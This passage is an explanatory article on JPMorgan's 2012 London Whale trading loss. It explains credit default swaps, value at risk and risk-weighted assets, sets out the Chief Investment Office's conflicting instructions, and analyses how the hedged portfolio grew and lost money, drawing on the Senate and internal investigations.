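# The London Whale: JPMorgan's 2012 Loss as a Failure of Authorised Trading and Altered Risk Models

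## The bank, the portfolio and the instruments

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The loss arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), a unit whose main job was to invest spare deposits safely. Markets were fairly calm that year, with no crash or wave of bankruptcies to explain a loss of that size. Bruno Iksil, a trader in the CIO's London office, held positions so big that other traders called him the London Whale, which gave the affair its name. His managers knew of the strategy and allowed it, though some of them also helped to understate its losses.

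At the end of 2011, JPMorgan had $1.128 trillion of deposits and $724 billion of loans, leaving about $400 billion to invest, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, a Yale case study (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014). The CIO managed some $350 billion, nearly twice the bank's shareholders' equity of $184 billion, mostly in government bonds, mortgage-backed securities and other highly rated debt. Because the money came from depositors, the unit's main regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks.

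Most banks leave this work to their treasury departments. JPMorgan made the CIO a separate unit in 2005, and by the end of 2011 it employed 428 people, 140 of them traders. According to press accounts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, an August 2012 briefing for Congress, similar units at other large banks held a smaller share of risky assets. The Service could not confirm this.

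Alongside the bonds, the CIO ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a book of credit derivatives meant to offset part of what the bank would lose if its borrowers defaulted. "Synthetic" means that the book held derivatives rather than the underlying loans or bonds. It made money every year from 2007 to 2011, about $2 billion in all according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), but lost roughly three times that amount in 2012.

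### Default swaps, indices and tranches

The basic instrument in the portfolio was the credit default swap. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. It works much like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the borrower's debt, so either side can use the contract to bet on the borrower's creditworthiness.

Zeissler and colleagues use the example of an investor who pays $5 million a year for protection on a $100 million bond. If the borrower defaults after two years and the bond is then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of the protection pays the investor the missing $60 million. The investor has paid $10 million in premiums, so the net gain is $50 million. If the borrower never defaults, the seller keeps the premiums and pays nothing.

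The $100 million is the notional, the face amount on which the two sides calculate their payments. Neither side stands to lose exactly that sum. The notional figures in the tens of billions that recur in this case measure the size of positions and are only a loose guide to their risk.

Traders say the seller of protection is long risk because the seller, like someone who owns the borrower's bond, gains when the borrower's credit improves. The buyer is short risk and gains when the borrower's credit worsens.

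These gains and losses can arise without a default. If the market price of the same protection rises from $5 million to $6 million a year, a buyer who has locked in the old price holds a contract worth up to $1 million for each year it has left to run, and the seller has lost as much. American accounting rules require banks to record such changes every day. A seller can therefore lose a great deal even if every borrower pays on time, and a buyer can lose just as much if investors become more confident and the price falls. The daily price of a position is called its mark. Marking credit derivatives takes some judgement because they trade among a fairly small group of dealers, who quote one price to buy and a higher one to sell, and the gap can be wide.

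The CIO traded mostly in indices, which are standard baskets of credit default swaps. The two that matter most here are the North American investment-grade index, which covers 125 companies with good credit ratings, and the North American high-yield index, which covers 100 with weaker ones. Someone who sells protection on $125 million of the investment-grade index has in effect sold $1 million of protection on each company. If one company defaults and recovery is again 40 cents on the dollar, the seller loses $600,000.

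Markit, the company that ran the indices, issued a new series of each twice a year. Trading tends to move to the newest series, which dealers call "on the run", and the older "off-the-run" series become harder to buy and sell in quantity. Iksil dealt heavily in an old one, the ninth investment-grade series (IG9). It dated from 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, and five of its companies had since fallen to high-yield ratings. Zeissler and colleagues explain that these downgrades made IG9 a closer match for the high-yield protection the portfolio already owned. IG9 still covered a different basket of companies, so its price could move differently.

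A tranche is a slice of an index's losses. Suppose a seller covers losses on the same $125 million contract up to 3 per cent of its value, or $3.75 million. Each default costs $600,000, so the seventh uses up the slice. The seller of protection on the next slice pays nothing until then, and earns a smaller premium because the risk is lower. The value of a low slice depends on whether a few companies fail, while the value of a high slice depends on whether many fail together.

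Banks usually quote the size of such a book as net notional, the difference between the protection sold and the protection bought. The Synthetic Credit Portfolio's net notional was $51 billion at the end of 2011. This measure can greatly understate the risk, because the two sides offset each other only if their prices move together. A trader who has sold $100 billion of protection on sound companies and bought $90 billion on risky ones has a net position of only $10 billion, but loses on both sides if the sound companies weaken a little while the risky ones recover.

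### Value at risk and risk-weighted assets

Banks therefore want a measure of what a whole book might lose, and the most common one is value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95 per cent confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about 5 trading days in 100, or roughly once a month. Banks often calculate VaR by taking today's positions, working out what they would have gained or lost on each day of the past year, and ranking the results. With 250 trading days, the thirteenth-worst result is about the 95 per cent VaR.

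The method has known weaknesses. The result gives no idea how bad the worst days could be. A quiet year produces a low number, whatever comes next. And a one-day loss is a poor guide for a holder who needs months to get out, which was the CIO's position: its trades had grown too large for the bank to unwind easily. The scale of the numbers shows the difference. When JPMorgan's investment bank took over most of what remained of the portfolio in July 2012, its VaR rose from $74 million to $113 million, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Executive Comments* (2012), the slides for that month's results. The portfolio had just lost $4.4 billion in a quarter. (The bank had cut the positions by then, so the two figures do not describe the same book, but cutting explains only part of so wide a gap.)

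Regulators require a bank to fund itself partly with capital, broadly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. How much capital it needs depends on how risky its assets are, so each asset counts towards a total, called risk-weighted assets (RWA), in proportion to its estimated risk. Cash or a US government bond may count for nothing, and an ordinary company loan for its full amount. Regulators watch the ratio of capital to RWA.

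A bank can raise this ratio by finding more capital or by shrinking RWA, and shareholders usually prefer the second. In July 2012 JPMorgan Chase estimated that under the coming international rules, Basel III, it had $132 billion of the relevant capital against $1,664 billion of RWA, a ratio of 7.9 per cent. It planned to reduce RWA to about $1,450 billion by 2014, which would lift the ratio to 9.1 per cent without new capital. A bank with a comfortable ratio can lend more or buy back its own shares, and JPMorgan wanted to buy back shares.

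Derivatives contribute heavily to RWA. The positions that moved to the investment bank in July added about $30 billion to its RWA, which ties up nearly $3 billion of capital at the 9.5 per cent ratio JPMorgan was aiming for. For trading books like this one, much of the RWA figure comes from the bank's own risk models, which are subject to regulators' approval. The bank can therefore lower the figure in two ways, by selling positions or by changing the model.

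### The people

Jamie Dimon had been JPMorgan's chief executive since the end of 2005, and Douglas Braunstein was its chief financial officer. John Hogan became chief risk officer for the whole bank in January 2012, so he was new to the post when the losses began.

Ina Drew headed the CIO from 2005 until May 2012 and, according to press accounts, reported directly to Dimon. Achilles Macris ran the London office under Drew. Javier Martin-Artajo reported to Macris and oversaw the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. Iksil was the portfolio's senior trader, and Julien Grout, a junior trader who worked for him, valued the positions each day.

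The CIO also had its own risk staff to check the traders. Irvin Goldman was the unit's chief risk officer, and Peter Weiland was its head of market risk. Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst in the CIO, built the VaR model that the unit adopted in January 2012.

### How the reported loss grew

JPMorgan raised its figure for the loss several times during 2012. The figures are easy to confuse because some cover a single quarter and others the year to date.

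| Date in 2012 | Reported loss | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $719 million | First quarter, at the traders' own marks |
| 10 May | Slightly over $2 billion | Second quarter up to that day |
| 13 July | $5.8 billion | First half of the year, after a restatement |
| 31 December | At least $6.2 billion | Whole year |

The $4.4 billion loss that JPMorgan reported in July 2012 was for the second quarter alone. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2012), the results filing of 13 July, lists it as a pretax loss from CIO trading among the items in the second-quarter results, and the bank's slides of the same day give the exact sum, $4,409 million. The summary of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) gives $4.4 billion as the loss by the end of June, as if it covered the whole half-year, but the first-quarter loss is additional.

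On the same day, the bank announced that it would cut its first-quarter revenue by $660 million because it no longer trusted the traders' marks. This raised the first-quarter loss from $719 million to $1,379 million. The losses for the two quarters total $5,788 million, or $5.8 billion. (The Congressional Research Service reports $1.6 billion for the first quarter, which does not fit these numbers.) The restatement left the bank's half-year profit unchanged because it moved $660 million of losses from the second quarter back to the first, when the bank had incurred them.

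Almost all of the remaining $0.4 billion or so was lost in the third quarter, since the total had already passed $6.2 billion after nine months, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*. In July the bank had estimated that extreme conditions could add between $800 million and $1.6 billion in losses, so the further loss was smaller than it had feared.

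The loss did not threaten the bank's survival. JPMorgan still earned a record $21.3 billion in 2012, and the Comptroller of the Currency, Thomas Curry, testified in June that the loss raised no question of solvency. But JPMorgan's shares fell by about 9 per cent the day after the May announcement, cutting its market value by some $14 billion, more than twice the eventual loss on the trades.

### The two main investigations

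Nearly everything known in detail about the case comes from two reports. A JPMorgan management Task Force published a 129-page report in January 2013. The Senate subcommittee's staff published theirs in March, with about 300 pages of text and another 600 of exhibits. Later accounts, including the Yale case study, draw heavily on both.

The Senate report is independent of the bank. Democratic and Republican staff wrote it together under Senators Carl Levin and John McCain, and its exhibits let readers check many of its claims against the bank's own documents. Its main gap is that the investigators could not interview Macris, Martin-Artajo, Iksil or Grout, the four people in London closest to the trades. The written record of what the four did is good, but the investigators had to infer their intentions from messages, recorded calls and the testimony of other people, some of whom had reasons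 to blame the London office.

The Task Force had easier access to staff and records, but it was investigating its own employer. Its head, Michael Cavanagh, was a serving senior executive of the bank. A board committee reviewed the work with its own lawyers and agreed with the substance. Even so, JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced both reports, included a footnote warning that others, including regulators, might see the facts differently. In *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, a piece for Fortune, Gandel (2013) called the exercise an inside job and pointed to the Task Force's statement that its views on Dimon were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached".

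That criticism applies mostly to the Task Force's judgements about senior management, and less to the bank's admissions. The bank had nothing to gain by inventing errors in its own risk model or bad faith in its traders' marks, and it admitted both while regulators were still investigating and shareholders were suing.

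## What the traders were told to do

The mandate for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio (its task, purpose and limits) dates back to 2006. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale A* (Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick, 2019) describes how Macris asked to start trading credit derivatives to manage risks left over from the bank's other businesses. The CIO, the same unit that wanted the new business, approved the request in May of that year. The approval document stated that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the unit's main regulator, did not need to consent.

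On paper, the new business was a hedge, a position that gains when something else the bank owns loses value. The CIO wrote that it would offset the bank's "cyclical exposure to credit". Borrowers tend to default together in recessions, when default protection gains value, so a lender that owns some protection has gains to offset its loan losses. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the approval set an initial VaR limit of $5 million, which suggests that the CIO planned a modest operation.

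A trader who knows only the purpose of a hedge does not know how much protection to buy. Suppose a bank estimates that a recession would cost it an extra $5 billion on its company loans, and decides to cover a fifth of that. It buys enough protection to gain about $1 billion in such a recession, and checks every few months that the protection still gains value when the loans lose it. If the loans shrink, the bank reduces the hedge. If the protection has grown until it would gain $4 billion, or would now lose money in a recession, a manager can see from the file that something is wrong.

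JPMorgan could not produce any document covering the five years after the approval that showed which assets the portfolio hedged, how the traders sized the hedge or how anyone tested whether it worked. Without such records, there was no basis for judging whether the portfolio was too large for its purpose. Its net notional grew from $4 billion at the end of 2010 to $51 billion at the end of 2011, while the bank's lending changed far less. JPMorgan conceded in July 2012 that its scrutiny of the portfolio had not kept pace as the trades became more complex.

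The traders followed a loose rule. According to the bank's risk staff, the CIO bought more protection when investors were worried about the economy and held less as the worries eased. This can work well if the traders judge the economy correctly, but it bases the size of the hedge on an opinion about the market rather than on the loans. Protection is also usually expensive when investors are worried.

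### A record of profits

Nobody had written down how to judge the portfolio as a hedge, but its profits appeared in the accounts every year. The portfolio brought in $170 million in 2008, $1.05 billion in 2009, $149 million in 2010 and $453 million in 2011. (These figures add up to $1,822 million. Zeissler and colleagues give $1,772 million, which matches the sum if the 2009 figure is rounded to $1 billion.) Most of the 2009 revenue came from protection that paid out when General Motors filed for bankruptcy.

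The 2011 result depended on a single trade. From the summer into the autumn, Iksil bought protection on a tranche of the North American high-yield index. The contract would pay a large sum if at least two of the companies in the index defaulted by 20 December 2011, and would otherwise expire worthless. Dynegy, a power company, filed for bankruptcy on 7 November, and American Airlines followed on 29 November. Estimates of the profit range from $400 million to $550 million. Rival traders called Iksil the "Caveman" for sticking with such a risky position.

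If American Airlines had filed for bankruptcy three weeks later, the trade would have made a large loss. The rest of the portfolio roughly broke even that year, with a result between a loss of about $100 million and a gain of about $50 million. Drew encouraged the traders to repeat the trade, although a manager could have concluded from these results that the portfolio now relied on the exact date of a bankruptcy.

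Pay also signalled, less explicitly, what the bank wanted from the traders. The bank set pay in the CIO mainly by comparison with investment bankers, although the unit's main job was to invest deposits safely. Senate investigators charted the unit's 2011 pay against that of similar posts in the investment bank. Zeissler and colleagues note that Drew received $15 million for 2010 and $14 million for 2011, while Dimon received $23 million each year. Investment bankers earn large bonuses by bringing in revenue. A hedge can lose money for years even when it works as intended, so somebody paid by that comparison has reason to worry about running one.

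This evidence is indirect. A benchmark does not set a trader's pay as a share of profits, and JPMorgan Chase had published principles under which pay was supposed to reflect several years' risk-adjusted performance, with advice from the risk and control staff. But those were general principles for the whole bank. The portfolio had no written test of success, so annual revenue was the easiest measure to use.

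### Hedge or speculation

When the losses became public, the bank maintained that the portfolio had been a hedge. According to the Congressional Research Service, Dimon said on 10 May 2012 that the CIO had made the trades to offset the bank's overall credit exposure. The bank's Task Force later wrote that the portfolio was intended "generally to offset some of the credit risk that JPMorgan faces", both as a lender and through the CIO's own investments.

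The bank argued that the portfolio protected it against extreme events. In June, Dimon told senators that the portfolio should earn a little in good times and a lot more when credit markets were under stress. Such a hedge does not have to match particular loans. No one trades default swaps on a family's mortgage or a small builder's overdraft, so a bank that fears a general collapse has to buy protection on something else that would lose value in the same collapse, and an index of large companies is a reasonable choice. The General Motors payout supports this account, since it came in a year when borrowers of all kinds were failing. So does the $149 million of 2010, a calmer year in which the CIO had cut the portfolio back.

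Other years fit the description of insurance less well. In 2008, when Lehman Brothers collapsed and credit markets seized up, the portfolio made only $170 million. Insurance also normally costs money when nothing goes wrong, yet the portfolio had never had a losing year before 2012. The traders may have timed their purchases well, or they may have held other positions that earned income in calm markets. Either way, they were doing more than holding insurance. It is also unclear whether the gains were large enough to be useful, because the bank had never written down how much it wanted to cover. The gain in the best year, roughly $1 billion, was about 0.14 per cent of the bank's outstanding loans at the end of 2011.

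The American Airlines trade is even harder to defend as a hedge. JPMorgan has been unable to explain what the trade protected. If the bank had lent heavily to the airline, the payout would have offset losses on those loans, but the bank has not identified any such loans. A contract that pays only if two companies go bankrupt before a fixed day in December is also a poor hedge against a recession, which could begin after the contract expires.

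In a 2007 report, five years before the loss, JPMorgan's internal auditors called the CIO's credit trading "proprietary position strategies". Proprietary trading usually means trading for the bank's own profit and not for customers. The phrase does not prove that the portfolio wasn't a hedge, because a bank also hedges on its own account and the auditors may have meant only that no customers were involved. Still, auditors who thought it was a hedge would probably have called it one and asked what it hedged.

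On 23 March 2012, the day Drew ordered the traders to stop trading, Iksil wrote in an instant message that in 2012, for the first time, Macris had begun to think "i could be of use other than to make money". He went on to mention protecting the whole group. The message suggests that Iksil, the senior trader on a supposed hedge, had spent the previous years thinking his job was to make money. He was under great strain that day and expected to be blamed for the losses, so the message can't be treated as a careful history of the portfolio, but he had no obvious reason to invent this detail.

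The regulators came to doubt the bank's account as well. In an internal email of May 2012, an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency referred to the bank's "make believe voodoo magic" hedge. Senator McCain went further when the Senate report came out. In remarks carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, McCain accused the bank of increasing its risk by labelling the portfolio a hedge when it was really engaged in proprietary trading. The label had legal weight, because American regulators were then drafting the Volcker Rule, which would bar banks from most proprietary trading but let them go on hedging. (The final version would require banks to document their hedges.)

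The Senate report is more convincing in this dispute, at least for 2011 and 2012. The portfolio's 2006 purpose made sense and it did pay out in 2009, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that it was never a hedge. It is safer to say that the bank had stopped checking whether the portfolio was a hedge. Dimon came close to agreeing in his June testimony, when he conceded that the portfolio had come to create new and possibly larger risks instead of protecting the bank.

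### The orders of December and January

In December 2011 Dimon and Braunstein told the CIO to reduce its RWA as part of bank-wide preparations for Basel III. The new rules would require far more capital for credit derivatives than the old ones, so most of the CIO's reduction had to come from the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. The improving economy also made protection less necessary. Senior managers at the bank and in the CIO recommended moving the portfolio to a neutral position, whose value would change little if credit in general got better or worse.

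On its own, this instruction was clear and cautious. A trader could have carried it out by closing positions until the RWA figure was low enough. But the traders also had other instructions, some given over the following weeks.

Drew wanted to keep the kind of protection that had paid off when American Airlines went bankrupt. The portfolio then lost money on the bankruptcy of Eastman Kodak, the photography company, in January 2012, and Drew wanted no more surprises like that. Zeissler and colleagues observe that both aims favoured buying protection on risky companies, which would make the portfolio larger.

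The traders were also to avoid a fire sale, meaning a hurried disposal at whatever price other dealers offered, and to take profit and loss into account. In a January email about the portfolio's results, Drew asked the London managers to "review the unwind plan to maximize p l", adding that there might be "a tad more room on rwa". Drew apparently wanted the cheapest way of closing positions, which was sensible. But as head of the unit, she was also ready to relax the RWA cut a little for the sake of the results, only a few weeks after the chief executive had ordered it.

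| Instruction | What it called for | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Cut RWA | Closing positions within the year | Closing them cost money and gave up protection |
| Keep the default protection that had paid off | Holding or buying protection on risky companies | The positions added to RWA, and the premiums fell due every year |
| Avoid a fire sale | Closing positions slowly and in small amounts | The RWA cut had a deadline |
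| Mind profit and loss | Avoiding large trading losses, and finding income to cover the premiums | Selling the protection and keeping it both cost money |

Nobody appears to have ranked these aims. That matters more than the conflict between them, since most jobs involve some conflict between cost, speed and quality. A trader could follow an order to cut risk and accept a loss of up to half a billion dollars in doing so, for example. The CIO's traders had a list of aims and no indication of which to sacrifice if they could not achieve them all.

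### Why selling could not satisfy them all

A trader normally exits a default swap by making the opposite trade or paying the other side to cancel the contract. Dealers charge for this through the gap between their buying and selling prices. The charge is minor on a small position, but on a very large one the price moves against the trader as the orders go through, and it moves further once other firms realise that a big holder wants to leave.

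The traders estimated that selling about 35 per cent of the portfolio would cut RWA by $10 billion and cost $516 million. That was more than the portfolio's entire revenue for 2011, including the American Airlines gain, and Drew was not willing to accept the cost.

The refusal was less foolish at the time than it looks now, after a loss twelve times the $516 million cost. The bank wanted less RWA in order to raise its capital ratio, but a trading loss reduces capital. On the bank's figures of July 2012, removing $10 billion of RWA at no cost would have raised the ratio by about 0.05 of a percentage point. Removing it for $516 million would have raised the ratio by less than 0.02 of a point, before any tax relief on the loss, so the cost would have cancelled about two thirds of the benefit. Someone concerned only with the capital ratio would have been right to look for a cheaper option.

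That calculation leaves out the risk of keeping the positions. A capital ratio does not show what happens to a holder who needs to exit later, in a worse market, with a larger position. The CIO treated the $516 million as an avoidable expense, but it was the cost of exiting while the portfolio's net notional was still $51 billion.

Selling would also have conflicted with the wish to keep default protection. If the traders had sold the protection they owned on risky companies, they would not have gained from another bankruptcy like that of American Airlines. They could instead have closed the trades in which they had sold protection on sound companies, but the premiums from those trades helped pay for the protection they owned. Without that income, the portfolio would have cost money every month without a bankruptcy.

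The other simple option was to stop trading and let the credit derivatives expire. The contracts in this portfolio had fixed lives of up to ten years. This would have avoided a fire sale and kept dealing costs low. But RWA would have fallen too slowly to meet the deadline, and in the meantime the portfolio would have kept gaining or losing value with the market, with no new trades to limit losses.

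Iksil favoured something like this, at least for a time. In a January email he wrote that the only course he could see was to "let the book simply die", accepting some losses along the way. He explained that trying to hold down losses instead was making the portfolio bigger. In another email that month he called the notional amounts "scary", warned that the gains would be limited unless something really unexpected happened, and asked his superiors what he should do.

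These messages complicate the usual story that a reckless trader talked the bank into a bad idea. Zeissler and colleagues say that in late January Iksil proposed expanding the existing strategy of buying protection on risky companies and selling it on sound ones. He probably did, but he also wrote that month that growing the positions was dangerous. He may have proposed the strategy despite the danger because he could find no other that met all his instructions.

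The remaining way to lower RWA was to change the model, which could reduce the figure substantially. In mid-January the CIO calculated the portfolio's RWA at $20.9 billion, while the bank's quantitative research staff had put the December average at $40.3 billion. The CIO pursued a model change alongside the trades and kept telling senior managers that its RWA reduction was on track.

The traders could sell and report a loss of about half a billion dollars, or add positions and hope to report none. Their pay depended on their results, and the Task Force found that nobody had told them they would be paid properly if they lost money while cutting risk. Without that assurance, they had good reason to think a loss would count against them, even though the chief executive had ordered the reduction. Such a promise would not have made the portfolio cheaper to sell, and Drew might still have refused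 the $516 million.

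## How the position tripled in three months

The traders were adding positions well before the order of December 2011. The portfolio's net notional grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. According to Zeissler and colleagues, the traders settled on their strategy around the middle of that year. They bought protection on high-yield companies and covered part of the cost by selling protection on investment-grade ones. In the first quarter of 2012 they did the same on a much larger scale. Net notional reached $157 billion by 31 March, after more than 4,300 trades, or almost 70 per working day. Because these are net figures, they understate how much the traders bought and sold.

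### The January decision

Drew had already refused to pay $516 million to sell about a third of the portfolio, and letting the contracts expire would have been too slow. At a CIO meeting on 26 January, Iksil instead proposed expanding the 2011 strategy by selling even more investment-grade protection than the high-yield protection they bought. The CIO's managers approved the plan, and the traders started on it immediately. Four days later, Iksil suggested to Martin-Artajo that they let the positions expire after all. That same day, the bank approved a new VaR model for the CIO that halved its reported VaR, which left room under its VaR limit for the trades.

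Trading more can be a reasonable way to carry out an order to cut risk. The portfolio owned protection on risky companies, so it lost money when credit improved, and credit was improving. By the end of January it had lost $100 million, with losses on 17 of 21 working days. A trader can neutralise such a position by getting rid of the protection or by adding a long-risk position that gains when the protection loses. If the new position is a good match, the book's value hardly changes when credit in general moves, just as if the trader had got rid of the protection.

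Selling a losing position at a poor price turns an estimated loss into a certain one and adds dealing costs, while selling new protection to another dealer costs little on the day. Packham and Woebbeking (2018), in *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing*, write that the position grew because the bank increased the notional to reduce risk without realising losses, and relied on similar credit indices to hedge each other.

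The plan also appeared to satisfy the other instructions, since it kept the high-yield protection and involved no fire sale. It seemed compatible even with the RWA target, because risk models usually calculate less risk when positions offset each other, so a larger but better balanced book can have lower RWA.

This depended on how closely the two sides of the book moved together. If they diverged, the bank would have two large positions that could both lose money, and it would have to exit both.

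### What premium income did for the results

A default swap's spread is its yearly premium as a percentage of the notional. Traders count spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so $10 billion of protection at a spread of 100 basis points costs $100 million a year. Spreads rise when credit worsens, which benefits whoever has bought protection.

"Carry" is what a position earns or costs if nothing changes. Suppose a trader owns protection on $2 billion of a high-yield index at 500 basis points. The premiums cost $100 million a year, or about $400,000 every working day. The trader can cover that cost by selling protection on $10 billion of an investment-grade index at 100 basis points, which brings in $100 million a year. If the trader sells protection on $12 billion instead, the book earns $20 million a year as long as markets don't move.

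The example also helps explain why the notional grew so fast. Investment-grade premiums are much lower than high-yield ones, so the trader has to sell about five dollars of investment-grade protection to pay for one dollar of high-yield protection. A trader who insists on keeping the high-yield protection at no net cost will therefore end up with a very large investment-grade position.

Carry is real income, but it is payment for bearing a risk. It comes in small, steady amounts, while the losses it compensates for are irregular and can be large. Annual revenue figures do not separate the two, so a book that earns carry in a quiet year can look as if its traders have been skilful when they have only been lucky. (The same confusion is possible with home insurance in a decade without storms.)

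In early 2012 the carry was also far too small to cover the losses. An extra $106 billion of protection sold at an assumed spread of 100 basis points would bring in a little over $4 million per working day, before the cost of any protection bought. The portfolio lost an average of $11 million per working day in the first quarter, even at the traders' favourable marks.

### A hedge that depends on a ratio

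In the same invented book, a hedged trader can lose money on both the long and the short position. The trader is long $10 billion of the investment-grade index and gains or loses $5 million for each basis point its spread moves, because one basis point on $10 billion is $1 million a year and the contract has about five years to run. The trader is also short the high-yield index, where each basis point is worth $1 million. The trader chose these sizes by assuming that high-yield spreads move five times as far as investment-grade ones.

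| Invented case | High-yield spread | Investment-grade spread | Short position | Long position | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit improves as assumed | Falls 50 | Falls 10 | Loses $50 million | Gains $50 million | Zero |
| Credit improves, investment grade lags | Falls 50 | Falls 4 | Loses $50 million | Gains $20 million | Loses $30 million |
| Credit worsens, investment grade moves too far | Rises 50 | Rises 16 | Gains $50 million | Loses $80 million | Loses $30 million |

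In the second case, both spreads fall as the trader expected, but the book loses $30 million because the investment-grade spread falls by 4 basis points instead of 10. If the trader makes both positions ten times as large, the same market move costs $300 million. The ratio between the positions is unchanged, so the book looks just as well hedged as before.

The portfolio lost money this way in the first quarter. Zeissler and colleagues describe how the protection it owned lost value faster than the protection it had sold made money. The portfolio was supposed to be neutral, but it lost money on 48 of 64 working days. If a balanced book were equally likely to gain or lose each day, it would be extremely unlikely to have at least that many losing days. The run suggests a persistent mismatch, although the days were not independent and the dealing costs of so many trades would also have made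 losing days more likely.

A trader who sees the long side gaining too little to offset the short side's losses may decide to add to it. In the invented example, doubling the investment-grade position to $20 billion would have raised its gain from $20 million to $40 million and cut the book's overall loss from $30 million to $10 million. But the doubled position is a hedge only if investment-grade spreads keep moving less than expected. If credit then worsens in the normal five-to-one ratio, with high-yield spreads up 50 points and investment-grade up 10, the short side gains $50 million and the long side loses $100 million, so the book has become a bet that credit will improve.

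On 11 April, John Wilmot, the CIO's chief financial officer, sent Dimon and Braunstein an analysis showing that the portfolio would lose money if spreads widened in anticipation of more defaults. It would therefore have added to the bank's losses at the start of a recession, although its stated purpose was to offset them. The portfolio might still have gained from a wave of actual bankruptcies among the riskiest companies, but that is much narrower protection.

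Correlation measures how closely two positions move together. It is 1 if they always move in a fixed ratio and 0 if their movements are unrelated. Suppose each side of a hedged book typically swings by $50 million a day. The whole book then typically swings by $50 million × √(2 × (1 − correlation)). At a correlation of 0.98, this is $10 million. At 0.90 it is about $22 million, so a drop of 0.08 in the correlation more than doubles the risk. At 0.5 it is $50 million, the same as for one side without a hedge.

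Packham and Woebbeking built a way to test a portfolio for such declines. Their model gives each pair of contracts a correlation that depends on how the two differ, for instance in maturity, in index series, or in whether the companies are investment-grade:

correlation = exp(−(β₁ × difference₁ + β₂ × difference₂ + …))

Two identical contracts have a correlation of 1. Each β measures how much one kind of difference between contracts lowers that correlation, and the bank can estimate it from past prices. A risk manager can test the effect of a weaker correlation between investment-grade and high-yield indices by raising the β for credit quality and recalculating the VaR. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.105 would lower the correlation of two contracts that differ only in credit quality from 0.98 to 0.90. A lower correlation reduces the risk of an ordinary portfolio of bonds or shares, because the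 holdings are less likely to fall together, but it usually increases the risk of a hedged portfolio.

When Packham and Woebbeking applied the method to the JPMorgan portfolio, they found it very risky, and they suggest that such tests might have led the bank to a better assessment. They were working years after the event and knew which relationship had failed, so this is weaker evidence than a warning issued at the time. But they point out that international banking supervisors had called for stress tests with "significant shifts in correlations" as early as 2006.

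### The cost of being large

The hedge would have been risky at any size, but the trades were also big enough to move the prices the CIO used to value its own positions.

When a large seller offers default protection, dealers lower the price they will pay for it. The lower price is a gain for anyone who has already sold that protection, including the large seller. Each new sale of IG9 protection therefore tended to improve the marks on the IG9 protection the CIO had already sold. Buying high-yield protection likewise tended to raise the price of the high-yield protection the CIO already owned. Even a trader who recorded every price honestly would have recorded prices that depended partly on the CIO continuing to trade.

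The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, found that the traders sold a net total of more than $7 billion of IG9 protection on 29 February, $4.6 billion of it within three hours. Month-end marks were due that day. The Commission treated the selling as manipulative conduct, and JPMorgan paid $100 million to settle the charge.

*A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) deals with this problem for investors who buy with borrowed money. As they buy, they push up the price, so their holdings look more valuable and their debts look smaller by comparison. When they sell, they push the price down, and an investor who looked solvent while buying may go bankrupt. Valuing positions at current market prices gives no warning of this. The paper proposes valuing a position at an estimate of what the holder could get by selling all of it. Although JPMorgan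 was in no danger of bankruptcy, the argument about valuation still applies, because the CIO was judging its strategy by marks that the strategy itself was supporting.

The cost of getting out also grows faster than the position. Suppose, in another invented case, that a trader who has sold protection on $10 billion of an index wants to buy it back, and that every $1 billion bought raises the spread by half a basis point. By the end the spread has risen by 5 basis points, and the trader has paid an average of 2.5 basis points more than the starting spread. At $5 million per basis point, the exit costs $12.5 million. For a $100 billion position, the spread rises by 50 basis points, the trader pays an average of 25 extra, and each basis point is worth $50 million. The exit then costs $1.25 billion, a hundred times as much for a position ten times as large.

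That probably overstates the cost, because each further trade tends to move the price less as an order grows. Studies of share trading often find that an order's total effect on price rises with roughly the square root of its size. On that assumption, a position ten times as large would cost about thirty times as much to close. VaR would rise only tenfold, so a manager who watched VaR alone would miss most of the increase in that cost.

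In *Risk management for whales*, Rama Cont, a mathematician at Imperial College London, and Lakshithe Wagalath, who teaches finance in France, argue that standard risk models concentrate on changes in market value and leave out the cost of selling. Their alternative, liquidation-adjusted VaR, adds that cost to the estimated loss, and they found that it makes a substantial difference for large, concentrated portfolios. In slides on the same work, they observe that banks and clearing houses also calculate collateral requirements from VaR-type measures, which take no account of a position's size relative to its market and so cannot reflect the cost of selling it.

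Banks knew about the problem in a general way. In *Living wills and LVAR could help kill liquidity risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, Cont said that most banks add a charge when a position passes some threshold and increase it with the position's size. He thought these charges had no theoretical basis and that banks kept them private because they would not withstand scrutiny. He was promoting his own method at the time, but his complaint is believable to anyone who has seen a bank choose a round number for an "illiquidity add-on".

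A reasonable objection is that the cost of selling matters only to someone who has to sell, and JPMorgan had $1.1 trillion of deposits and no need for cash. Unlike a hedge fund with impatient lenders, it could have held the swaps until they expired, collected the premiums and ignored the price in between. The only real losses on the protection it had sold would then have come from defaults.

The CIO had given up most of its freedom to hold the positions to expiry before it made the trades. Holding everything would have broken the order to reduce RWA during 2012, and the bank had to report changes in value whether it sold or not. The other parties to the contracts could also demand more collateral as prices moved against the CIO. Waiting was useful only if the bank's managers, shareholders and regulators would tolerate the reported losses, and by May 2012 they would not.

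### The other side of the trades

Some buyers of the swaps that the CIO sold were working out who the seller was. The trade newsletter Creditflux had reported in June 2011 that a little-known bank unit was distorting prices in high-yield tranches. In early 2012, hedge funds noticed that protection on IG9 was unusually cheap compared with protection on similar indices.

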